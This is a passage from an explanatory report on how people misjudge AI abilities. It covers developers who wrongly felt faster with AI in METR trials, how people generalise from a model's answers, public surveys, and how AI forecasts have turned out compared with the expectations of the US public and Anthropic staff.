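Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, some people had to do two tasks with AI and others did them alone. When both groups could choose whether to use AI for the next two tasks, those who had used it before chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was.

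#### Developers who felt faster

Professionals can make the same mistake about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

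Before the tasks, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer than they would have without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

People may feel faster with AI partly because they mistake easier work for faster work. In the experiment with GPT-4o, people who used AI reported less mental effort than those who worked alone, but took almost as long. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related study of 1,237 people, also found less effort but no difference in time. Neither study tested this on programmers.

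Becker and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show AI is useless to programmers in general. The participants knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less room for AI to help, and more than half had never used Cursor before. The result also applies only to the AI tools of early 2025.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had taken part before, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no saving, but METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the cases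 where AI helps most.

Programmers who say that AI speeds them up are therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025, but we still can't tell from their estimates how much faster they work. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median answer from technical workers was that they worked three times as fast with AI, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

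### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every task, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

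For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed consistent patterns, which Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict. It predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. For instance, a wrong answer to a simple question about colours was likely to affect what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a right answer wasn't.

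These are sensible ways to judge people. Somebody who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do basic arithmetic, because they had to learn it first and still use it. Somebody who fails at arithmetic is unlikely to know university physics. A model may not have learned things in this order, and it may fail at a task that looks easier than one it has just done. Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, answered a question about income and saving correctly but got a simple arithmetic expression wrong. It also kept track of which players had swapped positions in one football puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

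As a result, a more capable model can be worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues define a model's success in use as

success = Σ h(x) × t(x),

where h(x) is the share of its use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if it answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and a better one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, so it is always right. They assume the better model can do all three, and if they use it equally for each, it is right only two thirds of the time.

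Vafa and colleagues then tested eight language models against the expectations their small model predicted people would have. GPT-4 matched these best when users were willing to rely on an answer they thought more likely right than wrong. When users had to be 99% sure, it came last, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. But scores at this level ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, the best model. The models are also several generations old, so the study is better evidence of how people generalise than of how often current models fall short of their expectations.

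Other experiments suggest that people reason about models as if they were human. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were much closer to the choices people make than to its actual choices.

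If people expect AI to be humanlike, mistakes on tasks they find easy should damage their trust the most. Some studies have found this. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), for example, cites earlier work in which people underestimated detection systems that failed on images they found easy.

But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear sign that people would pay less to use an AI that fails at easy tasks than one that fails at hard tasks. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. It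 was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a tool with unusual weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are. People readily rely on calculators, for example, which are far better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Participants in their study saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the tool's weaknesses easy to spot. People who use a chatbot see its mistakes in no particular order, and a new model may not make the same ones.

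## Does the public expect too little of AI or too much?

Surveys measure what people think AI can do now, what they expect it to be able to do later, and how they feel about it. Researchers can check a belief about the present by testing AI systems, but they have to wait to check a forecast. Feelings can't be right or wrong in the same way, although they may rest on a mistaken belief.

People can judge AI's current abilities correctly and still misjudge what it will soon be able to do. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, which was probably true. He also thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. A year later, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting tournament, as he reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

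People can also fear AI while underrating it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a typical manager who uses AI mostly as a search engine and to improve emails and presentations. The manager doesn't understand the hype but worries about losing their job to AI. These attitudes can be consistent, because an employer can replace people with a system that does their work badly.

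### Why feelings are a poor guide to beliefs

In October 2026 the polling company CivicScience asked more than 7,300 US adults about six statements on AI and combined the answers into an index. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a score of 42 out of 100, which means feelings were more negative than positive. Yet people expected AI to make the economy grow without creating jobs. Anyone who expects that probably thinks AI is quite capable, so a low score doesn't imply a low opinion of AI's abilities.

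Predictions about jobs are also hard to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that 73% of Americans under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. They may have come to think AI is more capable, or become more pessimistic about what employers will do with it.

In Anthropic's first Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans, 70% of people who don't use AI at all worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day (Anthropic, 2026). Daily users may worry less because they have learned to work alongside AI, or because they have noticed its limits. They could have either a higher or a lower opinion of its abilities than people who never use it.

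Experts often expect more of AI than the public does and fear it less. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of Pew described a "night and day" gap between wary Americans and optimistic AI experts. But some people who build AI fear it because they expect a great deal of it, so how much somebody fears AI doesn't show how capable they think it is.

### What people think AI can do today

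The Public Record also included a direct question about ability. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov asked people how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks "today". The share who thought AI was as good as people or better ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research.

The closest measurement is probably GDPval, the test of office research and writing on which the best system scored 74% in February 2026. The two percentages are similar only by coincidence, since one is a share of people and the other a share of tasks. But if people had this kind of office research in mind, most of them were right. They would have been badly wrong about the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the best score at the time was 4%.

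We can't conclude much more from these answers, because "research" could mean anything from finding an address to designing an experiment. The question also didn't specify which AI system to consider, or whether to compare it with an expert or a beginner.

Few surveys ask about specific tasks, and fewer still ask about tasks where researchers know how often AI succeeds. A better survey would show people real GDPval assignments and ask how many of them AI would do as well as a professional. Steyvers and colleagues did something similar with quiz questions and found that people expected too much of the models, but they had deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about.

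Another approach is to compare the public with people who use the best models every day. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff in August 2026, using mostly the same questions. They described eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. In a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, Park (2026) notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do.

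This is evidence against the idea that the public as a whole greatly underrates today's AI. It is not conclusive, because the staff could be wrong too. The public's average estimate could also be right even if many individuals are wrong, with people who have tried only a free chatbot expecting too little and others expecting too much.

Regular users often say AI can do a large share of their work. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* describes a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), respondents said AI could do more of their work than Anthropic would have estimated from how people in their occupation use Claude. They may be overestimating AI, or they may not yet use it for everything it can do.

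Surveys of AI use can't show whether the public expects too little or too much of AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 workers about ten tasks and found that 25% of those who maintain records use AI to do so. The other 75% may think AI can't do the task, or they may never have tried using it.

### How forecasts have turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. He concluded that the public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

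The writer Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match human abilities in general by 2030. He also made forecasts as a member of LEAP, a forecasting panel. The table shows the main comparisons in his article.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
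| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, by METR's method | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
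| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd expected more of AI on the two benchmarks than most people did, so the typical forecast was even further off. The last row shows the largest miss. Over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave their estimates in December 2024, less than two years before the Navier–Stokes proof. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

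Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He thought the 2024 speed-up in progress might partly reverse, but it didn't. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Suppose a model's score goes from 2% to 4% in a year. After four more years, it will reach 12% if it keeps gaining two points a year, but 64% if it keeps doubling. The two patterns look almost the same early on, so a forecaster who thinks in points will expect far too little if the score is doubling.

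Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Todd thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. Overall, AI has advanced 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress is unusually fast. However, the largest AI company was earning far more in September 2026 than the scenario projected.

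#### How far to trust this record

Todd chose which predictions to compare, and a different selection can lead to a different conclusion. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct. That forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect ones include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

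AI Forecast Ledger counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its date, while Todd looks at how late it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, which the Ledger lists as a miss. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that by autumn 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own products and tools. So his prediction had nearly come true about a year late, but only at a company that builds AI.

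Todd's comparisons are less independent than they look. Better models raise benchmark scores, attract customers and increase revenue, so one surprise about the pace of progress can make several forecasts wrong. Todd was also judging his own forecasts, after people had accused him of falling for company hype. He does report his misses, and only three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range.

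Eighteen months is a short period, and progress during it was unusually fast. Between 2017 and 2022, many companies promised fully self-driving cars much sooner than they arrived, so a comparison from those years would have shown that predictions were too optimistic. Expert opinion can also change within months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes growing doubt in 2025 that AI would soon match people's general abilities, before many experts suddenly began to predict very rapid progress in early 2026. A survey's date can therefore affect whether its experts look too cautious.

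In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who have predicted AI well have mostly done so by extrapolating trends in technical progress, and that they have been much worse at predicting politics and culture. Todd's results therefore suggest that people will keep underestimating what AI can do, but the results are weak evidence on whether people underestimate its effects on society.

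### The public and Anthropic's staff

Sacher and colleagues compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees from all departments. The two groups agreed about today's AI but had very different expectations for 2030.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI will be able to handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |
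| Average share of their work time they expect AI to cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say a suitable task already takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only Americans with jobs, and the last only those who use AI at work. The public could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left these answers out. With them included, only about 31% to 34% of those asked said they expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

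The public's expectations may be rising. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof between the two surveys, which may have changed some people's minds.

Sacher and colleagues also used people's answers to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 under Anthropic's economic model. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At a steady 17.1%, the economy would double in about four and a half years. The US economy has usually grown by 2–3% a year, so even the public's answers imply exceptionally fast growth, though the figures depend heavily on the model.

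#### What the staff know

Staff at AI companies use new models weeks before the public does and, as VandeHei and Allen note, see early results from future models months ahead. They can also afford to let a model work for longer. In *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, Parekh (2026) estimates that one 36-hour research run in a lab uses 31 million tokens, about ten times what a customer could use in that time on a $200 monthly plan.

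They also see what happens when a whole organisation adopts AI. Zhou reports that Anthropic's non-technical staff each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. One salesperson built a business dashboard in three to four hours, which would previously have taken engineers several days.

#### What might bias them

People who expect AI to progress quickly are more likely to take a job at an AI company, where they work with colleagues who expect the same. Many also stand to gain financially if AI succeeds. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has filed the document that US companies submit before selling shares to the public. This financial interest can influence even honest staff, because people find it easier to believe predictions that would make them rich.

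Anthropic's employees may also overestimate AI because of the work they do. Programming is one of the things AI does best, so rapid progress at Anthropic is weak evidence of what will happen in a hospital or on a building site. The time savings they report are their own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

#### Which group is more likely to be right?

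Both groups could be right about their own work. A programmer at Anthropic may correctly expect AI to do 80% of their job by 2030, while a nurse correctly expects it to do far less. To find out how much the groups really disagree, researchers would have to compare people who do the same work.

The Nobel question concerns the same event for everyone, so the gap between the public's 39% and the staff's 91% is a real disagreement. Here the evidence favours the staff. AI has already solved a mathematical problem that the median researcher didn't expect it to solve until the 2050s, and the question is only whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery, not whether anyone will receive a prize for it. Unlike a proof, a discovery in medicine or chemistry may still need slow laboratory experiments, so 91% could be too high. But the public has underestimated recent technical progress, and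 39% looks too low.
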